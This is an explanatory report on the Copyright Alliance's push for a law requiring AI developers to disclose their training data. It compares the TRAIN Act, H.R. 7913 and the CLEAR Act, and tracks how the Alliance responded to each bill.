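# The Copyright Alliance and bills in Congress to disclose AI training data

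## What the Copyright Alliance is and what disclosure it asks for

The Copyright Alliance is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that advocates for American copyright owners. It wants a federal law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on without a license. The law would apply to generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video. Developers train these models on enormous collections of existing material, called training data, much of it copyrighted. Owners often cannot tell whether a given model was trained on their work. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to change that, including Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act and Senator Adam Schiff's CLEAR Act. The Alliance set out what it wanted from such a law in October 2023, before any of these bills existed.

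### Members on both sides

In a February 2026 statement, the Copyright Alliance (2026) said it represents the "copyright interests" of over two million individual creators and over 15,000 organizations, which is a looser relationship than membership. The individuals range from established authors and songwriters to hobbyists. The organizations include film studios, record labels, book and newspaper publishers, video game companies, broadcasters, sports leagues and software firms. Keith Kupferschmid, the chief executive, issues most of the group's public statements on AI.

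In comments filed with the U.S. Copyright Office on October 30, 2023, the Copyright Alliance (2023) named Adobe, Oracle and Getty as copyright owners that also develop generative AI models and belong to the Alliance or to one of its member organizations. Having such members probably shaped the disclosure rule the group proposes. Adobe trained its first Firefly model on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Under the Alliance's rule, a company that trains this way would have to disclose very little, while one that scraped the open web would have to disclose a lot. The Alliance gives other, decent reasons for this distinction, but it would have had difficulty persuading its own members to accept the same duty for every AI company.

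### What an owner has to prove

Copyright law gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Copying a novel into a training dataset reproduces it, so on the Alliance's reading of the law, the copy infringes unless a license or a valid defense covers it. The usual defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, including whether it "transforms" the original, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. The outcome depends heavily on the facts of each case. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) counted over 100 copyright suits against AI companies by June 2026, with fair use at issue in most of them. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argued against the defense in an October brief in the consolidated OpenAI litigation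 in New York, where the defendants have moved for summary judgment.

A disclosure law would leave the fair use doctrine unchanged. In a March 2026 statement, the Copyright Alliance (2026) repeated its view that judges should decide how the doctrine applies to AI training. Disclosure would settle the earlier question of whether a developer copied a particular work. The owner has to show this before the developer needs a defense, and only the developer knows for certain what it copied. Disclosure could also affect the defense. The Alliance argued in its 2023 comments that a developer who knew, or should have known, that it was training on pirated copies would have a much weaker claim to fair use. An owner can hardly make that argument without knowing where the copy came from.

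Copyright owners have mostly relied on indirect evidence that AI developers copied their work. The Copyright Alliance's 2024 essay *Transparency in Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* gives several examples. *The New York Times* filed a complaint against OpenAI that included long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word. Music publishers led by Concord presented similar evidence of song lyrics reproduced by Anthropic's Claude. Getty Images showed a court pictures from Stability AI's image model that contained Getty's watermark. In each case, the plaintiff infers that the model could not have produced such output unless the developer had copied the original. This is a good inference, but it helps only owners whose work a model happens to repeat, and a photographer with a few hundred pictures among billions may never find such a match.

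Journalists have uncovered some of the rest. In its 2023 comments, the Alliance cited a *Washington Post* analysis of C4, a Google dataset of web text, which found material from subscription sites and a pirate book site. It also cited an *Atlantic* investigation of Books3, a dataset with the full text of almost 200,000 books. The reporters could do this because they had access to the data. The Alliance said that other datasets of pirated books existed, but that only Books3 was on the open internet.

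Developers have grown more guarded. Meta, for example, declined to give details of how it trained the second version of its LLaMA model. The Alliance attributes this secrecy to the risk of lawsuits, since copyright owners may sue if they learn that a developer used their work. The group also says that disclosure would make infringement easier to prove, and that developers oppose it for this reason.

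### Why discovery is not enough

A plaintiff can already demand records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over evidence. In 2023 the Copyright Office asked whether the existing discovery rules were sufficient, and the Copyright Alliance answered that they were not. It wrote that federal litigation costs too much and takes too long for most individual creators, and that a well-funded opponent can use discovery to increase the expense. The Copyright Claims Board, a cheaper tribunal for small claims, allows only limited discovery, which the Alliance thinks is unlikely to uncover what an owner needs. The developer may not have kept any record of what it copied, or a separate company may have assembled the dataset and may hold the information instead. If several companies helped develop a model, the owner may have to pursue each of them.

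The point about missing records is the hardest to answer, because changing the discovery rules can't produce a document that nobody kept, while a legal duty to keep records could ensure that it exists. The complaint about cost is true but less specific to AI, because a copyright owner who had a disclosure would still have to pay for the rest of the case, including the dispute over fair use. The Alliance's proposal only partly covers datasets that other companies assemble. When the Copyright Office asked whether dataset creators should also have to keep and disclose records, the Alliance answered about model developers, who would have to note any changes to a dataset they acquired from someone else.

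### The disclosure standard

The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) had opened its study of AI that August and asked, among other things, how much developers should disclose about their use of copyrighted works. The Alliance's reply and its essay the following year give its fullest account of what it wants. Disclosure would be required of developers whose generative models are available to the public, directly or indirectly, and use other people's copyrighted works without a license. Models that a company keeps strictly to itself would be exempt. Open-source models would be covered, since the Alliance said it would likely oppose any special exemption for them. A company that builds its product on someone else's model would have the same duties as that model's developer and would also have to name the model.

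Each developer would have to keep records that show:

- which copyrighted works it used, how it used them and when;
- its legal basis for collecting the works, and how it acquired them;
- any additions, deletions or other changes to a dataset from a third party;
- whether it passed copies to anyone else;
- whether it still holds copies and, if so, for how long and with what security against leaks.

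Under the 2023 comments, developers would have to keep all this for at least seven years after the system goes out of public use. The essay has the same list without the seven-year requirement.

The Alliance wants developers to publish searchable databases of the works they used, so that owners can look for their own works using standard metadata, such as the artist and track name of a recording. Developers would also publish a database of the web addresses they had scraped. The Alliance does not think addresses alone would be enough, because an owner may not know every site that carries a copy of her work. Users could also ask the model itself whether it had trained on a particular work, and the developer would have to ensure that it disclosed the answer. This request is odd because a language model keeps no index of its training data, so it would presumably have to consult one of the databases.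 The Alliance also wants developers to publish the information carefully, so that the disclosures do not help spread unlicensed copies.

The Alliance argued that keeping these records would be neither difficult nor expensive, because developers clean and organize their datasets before training and other firms already sell software for tracking them. But it gave no cost estimate, and it described the burden as tracking datasets and sources, while its list of required records starts with individual works. A scraped web page does not come with a list of its copyright owners, and the Alliance complained in the same comments that developers strip out identifying metadata as they prepare material for training. Indexing individual works would take more effort than listing datasets, possibly much more.

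The Alliance told the Copyright Office that it saw no need at that time for an AI amendment to the Copyright Act that would apply broadly to all copyright owners. It did call transparency legislation necessary, but thought such a law would probably not be specific to copyright. It also insisted that developers who disclose their copying still need permission for it.

### The exemptions and the push toward licensing

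The Alliance would exempt from disclosure material not protected by copyright and works the developer owns, since a developer cannot infringe its own copyright. For licensed works, its 2023 position made disclosure subject to any reasonable confidentiality terms the owner and developer had agreed on. Its later essay exempts licensed works entirely.

The Copyright Alliance gave four reasons for this. First, an owner who worries about how a developer will use or protect a work can address that in the contract. Second, the owner has consented and has presumably been paid. Third, the owner presumably already knows that the developer is using the work. Fourth, and "perhaps most importantly", a company that dislikes disclosure can avoid it by buying licenses. Disclosing an unlicensed work exposes the developer to a lawsuit. A license would remove the duty to disclose and, if the developer keeps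 to its terms, most of the legal risk.

The incentive seems real, at least where the owner is easy to find and willing to sell a license. It is weaker for an illustrator working alone, and the Alliance acknowledged in 2023 that the market for training licenses had largely left out individual creators. The assumption that the licensor knows about the use and has been paid may hold for the copyright owner, but the owner is not always the author. If a writer has assigned her copyright to a publisher, her book could be in a training set under the publisher's license, and because of the exemption she would have no record to search.

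The essay also proposes that disclosure should not apply where it would conflict with contracts, collective bargaining agreements or other laws, such as privacy law. A footnote to the Alliance's 2023 comments has much the same list, but there it seems to have the opposite effect. A developer would lose the exemption for its own works if, for example, a union agreement required disclosure. The newer exemption makes sense for privacy law, but applying it to contracts could greatly weaken the disclosure rule. Read literally, it would let a developer acquire a scraped dataset from a supplier with no rights in the contents, sign a confidentiality clause, and cite the clause as grounds for disclosing nothing. The Alliance is very unlikely to have intended this, since its 2023 comments condemn "data laundering", in which a developer avoids accountability by relying on datasets that others gathered.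 A bill based on the essay would still need to close this gap.

### The 2025 comments

The Copyright Alliance made its case to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy twice in 2025. Its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* answered a call for comments from February, and its *Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* answered another from September. As before, the Alliance limited its request to generative models open to the public and to works that the developer neither owns nor licenses. But its passages on transparency left out the list of records, the seven years and the databases. The Alliance instead asked that developers keep "adequate and proportionate records" and make them public and searchable "as appropriate". "As appropriate" dates from 2023, but "proportionate" is new, and a developer's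 lawyer could use it to argue for a narrower duty.

The Alliance's arguments for disclosure changed more than its request did. In 2023 it argued that disclosure would help owners and developers resolve questions about infringement, fair use and license terms. In 2025 it told the Trump administration that disclosure would build consumer trust and, in the later comments, that nobody should consider it an impediment to American dominance in AI. The administration had said it wanted a "light touch" on AI regulation. The Alliance asked for "no touch" on copyright and licensing, and said disclosure of unlicensed training material was the one area where a light touch would be suitable.

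Neither set of comments withdraws the 2023 list, so the shorter version may reflect the audience more than a change of position. When the Copyright Alliance (2025) responded to the TRAIN Act that July, Kupferschmid called for "reasonable transparency requirements" without saying what they should contain. In February 2026 he still linked the demand to unlicensed works and to systems that businesses offer to the public.

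## How the bills would make developers disclose

Members of Congress have proposed two ways to get this information from AI developers. Adam Schiff's bills of 2024 and 2026 would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in their training data, even if no one asks. Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who suspects that a developer used her work get an administrative subpoena from a court clerk without suing first. The subpoena would order the developer to hand over the relevant records. None of these bills would ban training on copyrighted works or make developers pay for them.

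### The 2024 notice bill

Schiff introduced H.R. 7913, the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024*, in April 2024, while he was still in the House. The bill would require anyone who creates or significantly alters a training dataset for a generative AI system to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The notice would have to include "a sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works used" and, if the dataset is on the public internet, its web address. The Register would put every notice in a public online database.

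The bill does not define "sufficiently detailed". A list of titles and authors would let a novelist find her book, but "several million books in English" is arguably a summary too, and it would be useless to her. Agencies often fill such gaps with regulations, but the only regulations H.R. 7913 requires concern the penalty. In *The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act*, the copyright lawyer Anna Chauvet (2024) warned that the result might be a database of inconsistent notices that is hard for copyright owners to search.

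The bill defines "copyrighted work" very broadly, as any work that US copyright law protects. Protection begins as soon as someone writes or records an original work, so the definition includes most blog posts and holiday photographs. The bill does not exempt works that the developer owns or has licensed. Its definition of an AI system is narrower, covering only products "designed for use by consumers". A drafting tool sold only to law firms would presumably need no notice.

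The duty to disclose falls on whoever made or altered the dataset, which may not be the company that trained the model. If a company trains a chatbot on a nonprofit's unaltered dataset, the nonprofit, not the company, has to file. The nonprofit's deadline depends on when the company releases the chatbot, which the nonprofit may not know.

The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. Developers would have to file notices for systems already available to consumers within the next 30 days, by day 210, and for newer systems at least 30 days before release. The Register would have 180 days from the effective date, until day 360, to issue rules for calculating the penalty for not filing. The deadline for existing systems could therefore pass up to 150 days before those rules are issued.

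Those rules would matter because the bill sets a minimum penalty of $5,000 and no maximum. It also doesn't say whether the minimum applies once, per missing notice or per missing work. A large developer could afford to pay $5,000 once, and might prefer that to publishing a list that plaintiffs' lawyers could use to sue it. At $5,000 per work, a developer that left out a million works would owe $5 billion. H.R. 7913 gives copyright owners no right to sue to enforce the duty.

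### What the CLEAR Act changes

In February 2026 Schiff, by then a senator, and John Curtis introduced a successor, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act. It keeps the public database and the undefined "sufficiently detailed summary", but it requires a summary of "each copyrighted work" in the dataset, so developers would find it harder to defend a one-line description of millions of works.

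The largest change is that copyright owners could sue in federal court if a developer used a covered work without filing the required notice. The judge could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure to file, order the developer to stop using the work until it files, and award the owner legal fees. The owner would not have to prove infringement, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer (2026) noted in *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners*, so a developer with an excellent fair use defense could still lose.

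The penalty would go to the Copyright Office to help cover its running costs. Snell & Wilmer compared the arrangement to a bounty, though the comparison seems loose because the owner who sues would not receive the penalty. If she won, she would recover at most her legal costs and get the notice she was already owed. This would make the right to sue more attractive to trade associations and large publishers than to individuals, who would have to find a lawyer willing to wait for a fee that the judge might not award.

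The bill caps each developer's penalties at $2.5 million a year, a minor expense for the largest AI companies. At the minimum rate, a developer would reach the cap after 500 penalties, which would happen quickly if every omitted work counted separately. But the text refers to each instance of failing to submit a notice, which suggests far fewer penalties.

The order to stop using the work is probably the more serious threat, and the cap does not limit it. A developer can't easily take one novel out of a model it has already trained, so a broad order could force it to withdraw the model. The developer could end the order at any time by filing the notice. The bill leaves unclear whether continuing to sell a finished model counts as "using" the works in its training data, so the pressure on developers depends on how courts interpret the word.

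An owner could sue when a developer uses her work without filing a notice, but she would still have to show that it used her work. If the developer filed nothing, she would have to start with the same indirect evidence that owners rely on today. She could then use discovery to find the rest of the evidence.

The CLEAR Act also covers far fewer works than the 2024 bill. It applies only to works registered with the Copyright Office and to pre-1972 sound recordings that their owners have listed there. Copyright exists without registration, and most people who post writing or pictures online never register them, so the bill would leave out nearly all amateur work. It would also leave out much professional work, including work by foreign authors, who can sue for infringement in the United States without registering. The restriction presumably helps developers, who could check their data against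 a finite set of works.

The newer bill is broader in other respects. Anyone who uses a dataset to train or release a model would have to file, including the company in the earlier example. The bill covers commercial use inside a company, even if no outsider sees the model. It also covers models released for free, so it would apply to open-source developers.

The dates are also more sensible, at least for existing models. The Register would have until day 360 to issue rules on the form and content of notices. Notices for existing models would be due 30 days after those rules, so by day 390 if the Register met the deadline. The deadline for new models would not depend on the rules, so the developer of a model released on day 250 would have to file by day 220, possibly months before the rules appeared.

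### The TRAIN Act's subpoena

Under the TRAIN Act, the copyright owner would have to start the disclosure process. Welch introduced the current Senate version, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), in July 2025. A House bill with the same provisions, H.R. 7209, followed in January 2026. Both would add a new section to the Copyright Act.

An owner can start the process if she has a "subjective good faith belief" that a developer trained a generative model on at least one of her works. "Subjective" suggests that the belief must be honest but need not be well founded. Jiaxin Chen, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026, thought owners would still need to investigate informally first. That would be prudent, since the owner must swear to her belief, but the bill does not require her to submit evidence for it.

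The copyright owner files a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. In the declaration, she says that she believes the developer used her works and wants the records to find out whether it did, and she promises to use them only to protect her rights. If the papers are in proper form, the clerk must sign the subpoena without a judge's review and return it to her to deliver to the developer.

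The developer must then "expeditiously" disclose either copies of the works it used or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" those works. The bill sets no specific deadline. The owner can ask only about her own works, so she could not use a subpoena to obtain the whole dataset. She also may not show the material to anyone else "without proper authorization or consent". A court would presumably let her use it as evidence, but the bill does not specify who can give authorization. If read strictly, this clause could stop two novelists from comparing what they received, making it harder for them to organize a joint lawsuit.

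Otherwise, the ordinary federal rules for subpoenas would apply. A developer could ask a judge to cancel an improper subpoena, and a judge could hold a developer in contempt for ignoring a valid one. If the developer did not comply, a court would also presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

The presumption would spare the owner from having to prove copying, the hardest part of her case, but the court would still decide fair use. Some developers might therefore prefer the presumption to disclosure. If a company took a novel from a pirate site, its records could damage its fair use defense, while the presumption would establish only that it had copied the book. This makes the threat of contempt important for getting developers to comply. Even a developer that complied might not have to reveal the pirate site, because the bill requires it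 to identify the works but not where it got them.

The TRAIN Act would not require developers to keep complete, traceable records of their training data, although Chen wrote that it would. It does create an incentive to keep them, because a developer that couldn't identify the works it had used might be unable to comply, and would then face the presumption. A copyright owner would have more trouble with a developer that replied that it had found nothing, because the bill does not require the developer to swear to its answer and the owner would have little means of checking it.

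If a copyright owner requested a subpoena in bad faith, the developer could ask the court to punish her under Rule 11, the federal rule on abusive court filings. Bad faith would be hard to prove because the standard is what she honestly believed.

### How the subpoena changed, and where it came from

In November 2024, Welch had introduced an earlier version, which the legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists as S. 5379. The 2024 text has the same declaration, presumption and role for the clerk. It has no confidentiality duty or sanctions for bad faith, so the 2025 changes mostly protect developers.

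The 2025 version also explicitly bars owners from requesting records of other people's works. The older text already referred to works "likely owned or controlled by" the requester, but the declaration described the purpose as obtaining "the training material", which might have been read to mean all of it. Welch also changed who can receive a subpoena. The 2024 version covered anyone who "develops or deploys" a generative model, which would have included a shop running a customer service chatbot on someone else's model. The 2025 version covers those who make, own or substantially modify a model and also take part in curating its data or training it. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model would qualify. A company that only compiles datasets probably would not, despite a reference to "third party" curators, because the definition requires a role in both the model and the data.

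Senator Peter Welch's office wrote in a 2024 summary that it had modeled the TRAIN Act's subpoena process on the one for internet piracy in section 512(h) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under that section, a film studio that finds a pirated copy online can have a court clerk issue a subpoena ordering an internet company to identify the person responsible. The TRAIN Act copies much of the section's wording, including the clerk's duty to "expeditiously issue" the subpoena.

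To get a piracy subpoena, the studio must also attach a takedown notice that identifies the work and the infringing material, and gives the internet company enough information to find that material. *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications* (Christen 2025) concerned a subpoena that the owners of the film *Fall* obtained for the identities of 29 Cox customers. Cox identified 28 of them, but the remaining customer objected that he had left his Wi-Fi without a password and had not downloaded the film. The Ninth Circuit later held the subpoena invalid because Cox had only provided internet connections. It had no stored copy to remove, so the owners could not have sent it a valid takedown notice.

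The TRAIN Act has no equivalent to the takedown notice, and it could hardly have one, since an owner who could point to the copy in the dataset would not need the subpoena. But without the notice, the requester does not have to show anything concrete, as the older process required. The subpoena would also make an AI developer provide evidence against itself, whereas Cox had to give up information about its customers.

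The two laws also treat missing information differently. An internet company has to identify an infringer only "to the extent such information is available" to it. The TRAIN Act omits that qualification, which supports the view that a developer without records would have failed to comply. A judge might still hesitate to presume copying just because a company could not produce a document it never had.

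### One photographer under both designs

Consider a wedding photographer who suspects that a company trained its image generator on her work. She has 2,000 pictures on her website, all published in the same year, and has registered none of them. Professional Photographers of America (2024) testified to a House committee that fewer than 3 percent of professional photographers register their work.

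Under H.R. 7913, a photographer could search a free public database for notices from any company. She might find her photographs if the notice for an image generator listed individual images or the websites they came from, but a notice that described only "licensed and publicly available images" would not tell her whether hers were used. She could complain to the Copyright Office about a missing or useless notice, but she could not sue over it.

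Under the CLEAR Act, the company would have to mention her pictures only if she registered them. The U.S. Copyright Office's group option for published photographs allows up to 750 in one application, so she would need three. The photographers' group puts the fee at $55 each, or $165 in total. Each application can take up to two hours. If she registered everything she shoots, 50,000 pictures a year would require 67 applications, which would cost $3,685 and take up to 134 hours. The group puts average income in the profession at $38,000. She could reasonably register only the pictures that are online, although her clients post her pictures too. She would also have to register before the company filed its notice, because the bill does not require the company to update the notice when someone registers a work later.

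If the company then left out her registered pictures, she could sue. She would have to show that it had used them, and any penalty would go to the Copyright Office.

Under the TRAIN Act, she could request a subpoena without first registering her pictures, though she would presumably have to send the company copies so that it could look for them. If it found 40 of them, she could register those 40 in one application and then sue for infringement, which American owners can't do without registering. She would usually lose the right to statutory damages, the fixed sums that courts can award without proof of loss, because she registered so late. If the company ignored the subpoena, she could sue and the court would presume that it had copied her pictures.

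She would have to repeat this for every developer she suspected, and could not tell other photographers what she found. A useful public notice would inform all the photographers at once, including those who had never suspected anything.

### The bills against the Alliance's standard

The Copyright Alliance wants developers to keep detailed records of the unlicensed works used to train publicly available models, and to let copyright owners search those records. The three designs compare with that standard as follows.

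| What the Alliance wants | H.R. 7913 (2024) | CLEAR Act (2026) | TRAIN Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for licensed works | No | No | No |
| Duty limited to publicly available models | Consumer products only | No, includes internal commercial use | No, includes internal use |
| Public, searchable record | Public database, no search standard | Public database, no search standard | None |
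| Coverage of unregistered works | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duty to keep records | No | No | No |
| Source, date and use of each work | Not required | Register's rules might require it | Not required |

The lack of an exemption for licensed works matters most in the notice bills. The Alliance wants companies to be able to avoid disclosure by buying licenses. But under H.R. 7913, a developer that had licensed every work would have to file the same sort of notice as one that had scraped them all, and the CLEAR Act would treat the two alike for registered works. The notice would carry less risk for the licensed developer, but it would still have to do the paperwork and disclose its sources.

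The omission would matter less under the TRAIN Act, because only the copyright owner can request disclosure, and an owner who sold a license has little reason to. The omission might even help some authors. The bill allows requests from a "beneficial owner" of a copyright, a term courts generally apply to an author who transferred her copyright in return for royalties. If her publisher licensed her book for training without telling her, she could use a subpoena to find out.

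The CLEAR Act could come closest to requiring the records on the Alliance's list, since the Register could write much of that list into the rules on what notices must contain. The scope of those rules would depend on how much a "summary" can include. Congress could exempt licensed works from either notice bill by adding one sentence. Adding a public record to the TRAIN Act would take more extensive changes, because the bill relies on private requests and makes the answers confidential.

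## What the Alliance said about each bill and what Congress did

Since 2023, the Copyright Alliance has asked for AI developers to disclose their training data. It thanked the senators who introduced the TRAIN Act in 2025 and the CLEAR Act in 2026, but it did not ask Congress to pass either bill in those statements. Congress has passed none of the disclosure bills, and those still pending will lapse in January 2027.

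### How the Alliance supports a bill

The Alliance has supported individual bills, such as the Pro Codes Act, which would let organizations that write technical standards keep their copyright after governments adopt the standards into law. The Copyright Alliance's *April 2024 Roundup of Copyright News* (2024) reported that the House Judiciary Committee had approved this bill by 19 votes to 4 and that the Alliance had issued a statement in support. The roundup also covered H.R. 7913, which Schiff had introduced on April 9. The Alliance described the bill's notice, public database and $5,000 minimum penalty but offered no opinion on them.

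Two years later, the Alliance again used different language for the two kinds of bill. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026) said the Alliance had issued "a supportive statement" when senators introduced their version of the Pro Codes Act. Its *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) said only that the Alliance had issued "a statement regarding the bill's introduction" for the CLEAR Act. The word "supportive" is weak evidence on its own, since whoever wrote the roundup may not have given it much thought, but the CLEAR Act statement itself is worded just as carefully.

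Other copyright groups have been much more direct about the disclosure bills. Mitch Glazier, who runs the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), said of the 2025 TRAIN Act that his group would "strongly urge passage into law". The Authors Guild said of the CLEAR Act, "This bill has our strong support".

### No position in 2024

In an undated essay, *Requiring AI Transparency Won't Destroy the Trade Secrets of AI Companies*, the Alliance named H.R. 7913 among several bills from that year that would make AI companies disclose their training data to the public, and said it had "taken no position on these bills". The essay was mainly a rebuttal of the companies' claim that disclosure would expose their trade secrets, but in it the Alliance also called "reasonable transparency requirements" one of the most important steps Congress could take.

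The Alliance probably published the essay in the autumn of 2024, before Welch introduced the TRAIN Act on November 25. The essay mentions a blog post from "over the summer" and notes that the EU's AI Act had entered into force on August 1, 2024, but it does not mention the TRAIN Act, which would have been an obvious example. If so, "no position" does not indicate the Alliance's view of the TRAIN Act. It can't apply to the CLEAR Act, which Schiff and Curtis introduced more than a year later.

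### The hearings of July 2025

On July 16, 2025, a House and a Senate subcommittee each held a hearing on AI and crime. Kupferschmid submitted written testimony to both as a statement for the record, which does not require appearing as a witness. The House statement is Kupferschmid's *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid* (2025), and the U.S. Senate's *Addendum to Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025) contains an almost identical text.

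Over 13 pages, Kupferschmid argued that AI companies had taken huge numbers of pirated works from illegal online libraries, and that this should weigh heavily against a fair use defense. He described how companies obtained the files, including through file-sharing networks that also send copies to other users. He said licensing was a workable alternative and rejected the argument that copyright endangers national security. He did not ask for a disclosure requirement or mention any of the disclosure bills.

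Timing could explain why Kupferschmid left out the bills. The 2024 versions had lapsed that January, and Welch did not announce the new TRAIN Act until July 25. Kupferschmid's failure to mention disclosure at all is a little harder to explain. Welch's office later said that Welch had used a Judiciary subcommittee hearing that month to stress the importance of passing the TRAIN Act. Kupferschmid also relied on lawsuits against Meta and Anthropic to show what those companies had downloaded, so he could easily have added that a disclosure law would bring out such facts without a lawsuit.

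He did make another legislative request, writing under "Additional Final Points" that the Alliance "strongly supports" a system in which courts could order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. That request was more relevant to the Senate hearing, which was about AI companies' use of pirated works, than to the House hearing, which was about AI and criminal exploitation more broadly. The Alliance did not ask Congress for a disclosure law at either hearing that day.

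### Thanks for the TRAIN Act

On July 28, the Copyright Alliance responded to the new TRAIN Act by thanking Welch and his cosponsors, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Schiff, "for their commitment to transparency requirements". Kupferschmid said he looked forward to working with them and others to ensure that "transparency legislation that protects copyright owners" becomes law, but that phrase does not specify which bill he meant.

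He also repeated the 2024 essay's sentence about "reasonable transparency requirements" almost word for word, changing "Congress and the Administration" to "lawmakers". The Alliance's essay took no position on any bill, so the sentence can't be an endorsement by itself.

The Copyright Alliance was warmer in its review of the year, *Copyright in Congress*. It called the TRAIN Act "a welcomed federal-level effort" to address an "appalling lack of transparency" about the works AI companies had used. It is fair to say that the Alliance welcomed the bill, which is more than thanking a senator, but it still did not urge Congress to pass it.

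Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced the House version, H.R. 7209, on January 22, 2026. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from January 2026* (2026) briefly and neutrally describes the subpoena process but mentions no statement from the group. The next month's roundup did mention the Alliance's statement on the CLEAR Act, so the group probably issued none on H.R. 7209, perhaps because it had already responded to the Senate version.

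### A more guarded welcome for the CLEAR Act

When Schiff and Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act on February 10, 2026, Kupferschmid said they had done so in recognition of an "urgent need for transparency". The Copyright Alliance thanked them for their "tremendous ongoing support of creators". The Alliance used stronger language here than it did for the TRAIN Act, but it was praising the senators and the goal.

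The statement ends much as the earlier one did, except that Kupferschmid now wanted "appropriately crafted and effective transparency legislation" to become law. He was probably leaving room to ask for changes to the CLEAR Act, though he did not say it was badly drafted, and the phrase could be a compliment to it. The Alliance might seek amendments to the bill's coverage of licensed works and of models used only inside a company, since both go beyond what it has asked for.

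### Who endorsed the bills

The sponsors published lists of endorsers with each bill, and the Alliance is on none of them. Rep. Adam Schiff's office listed 22 groups in a one-page summary, *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act*. For the TRAIN Act, Senator Peter Welch's office published lists in *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2024) and *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), and Congresswoman Madeleine Dean's office published one in *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*. Schiff's Senate office published the longest list, with 34 names, in *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026).

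| | H.R. 7913 (April 2024) | TRAIN Act (Nov. 2024) | TRAIN Act (July 2025) | H.R. 7209 (Jan. 2026) | CLEAR Act (Feb. 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers listed | 22 | 25 | 26 | 19 | 34 |
| Copyright Alliance | No | No | No | No | No |
| RIAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authors Guild | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Association of American Publishers | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| News/Media Alliance | No | Yes | No | No | No |
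| Motion Picture Association | No | No | No | No | No |

Nine groups are on all five lists, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys. Music organizations are especially common.

A group's absence from a bill's list of endorsers is weak evidence that it did not support the bill, since it may not have replied to the sponsor's office in time. The Copyright Alliance's absence carries some weight, however, because sponsors accepted qualified support, and it could presumably have joined on similar terms five times. Welch's office counted the News/Media Alliance as an endorser in 2024, although that group said it wanted to work with him "to refine this legislation". Schiff's office collected supporters' comments on the CLEAR Act in *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026) and included the Songwriters Guild of America,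 which offered only "support in principle" and hoped Congress would pass "the best version of this legislation".

In the standard description of itself in a July 2025 press release, the Copyright Alliance (2025) called itself "the unified voice of the copyright community" but added that its views may not reflect those of any individual or organization. Similarly, an endorsement by the Authors Guild does not commit the Alliance, even though many endorsers come from industries that the Alliance says it represents, such as recorded music and book publishing.

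The endorsement lists may help explain the Alliance's reticence. The Alliance also represents film studios and software companies, and neither the studios' trade association nor Adobe, Oracle or Getty endorsed any of the five bills. An umbrella group would find it awkward to campaign for a bill that some of its largest industries had not backed. But Adobe's work as an AI developer does not fully explain why it endorsed none of them, because Bria, an AI company that says it trains entirely on licensed content, endorsed the CLEAR Act even though it would have to file notices for registered works it had licensed.

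Federal lobbying reports show which bills an organization lobbied on, but the organization does not have to report whether it supported a bill, opposed it, or only wanted it amended.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On March 18, 2026, Blackburn released a draft of a broader AI bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, for comment before formally introducing it. The bill would set national rules for AI and override state laws. According to the Alliance's March roundup, the draft explicitly stated that using copyrighted works without permission to train AI is not fair use. The plans Blackburn outlined in December 2025 had also included a requirement that AI companies publish a "Training Data Use Record".

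Two days later the White House published its own legislative framework. The administration said it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, but it acknowledged disagreement and supported letting the courts decide. It urged Congress to avoid "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question. It also said Congress could consider helping copyright owners negotiate licenses collectively without breaking antitrust law, as long as Congress did not specify when a license was required.

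The copyright passages that the Alliance quoted from the framework contain no proposal for disclosure, but they do not clearly rule it out. A disclosure law would not change the fair use doctrine, and the administration also asked Congress to keep monitoring whether new legislation was needed "to fill potential gaps". An opponent could reply that disclosure would affect the courts' decisions in practice by giving plaintiffs evidence they would not otherwise have.

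The Copyright Alliance praised both documents in a single March 20 statement, which did not mention disclosure. It was pleased that the White House would leave fair use to judges, and pointed out that the Supreme Court considers "bright-line rules" inappropriate there. It also thanked Blackburn for her "thoughtful and comprehensive" draft and said it would "especially applaud" the provisions on using copyrighted works for AI training. But the draft would set a bright-line rule by declaring that unauthorized training is never fair use. The Alliance may have had other parts of the draft in mind. Otherwise it was applauding two incompatible proposals, which is a good reason not to read its praise for any bill's sponsors as support for the text.

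### The Justice Department's brief

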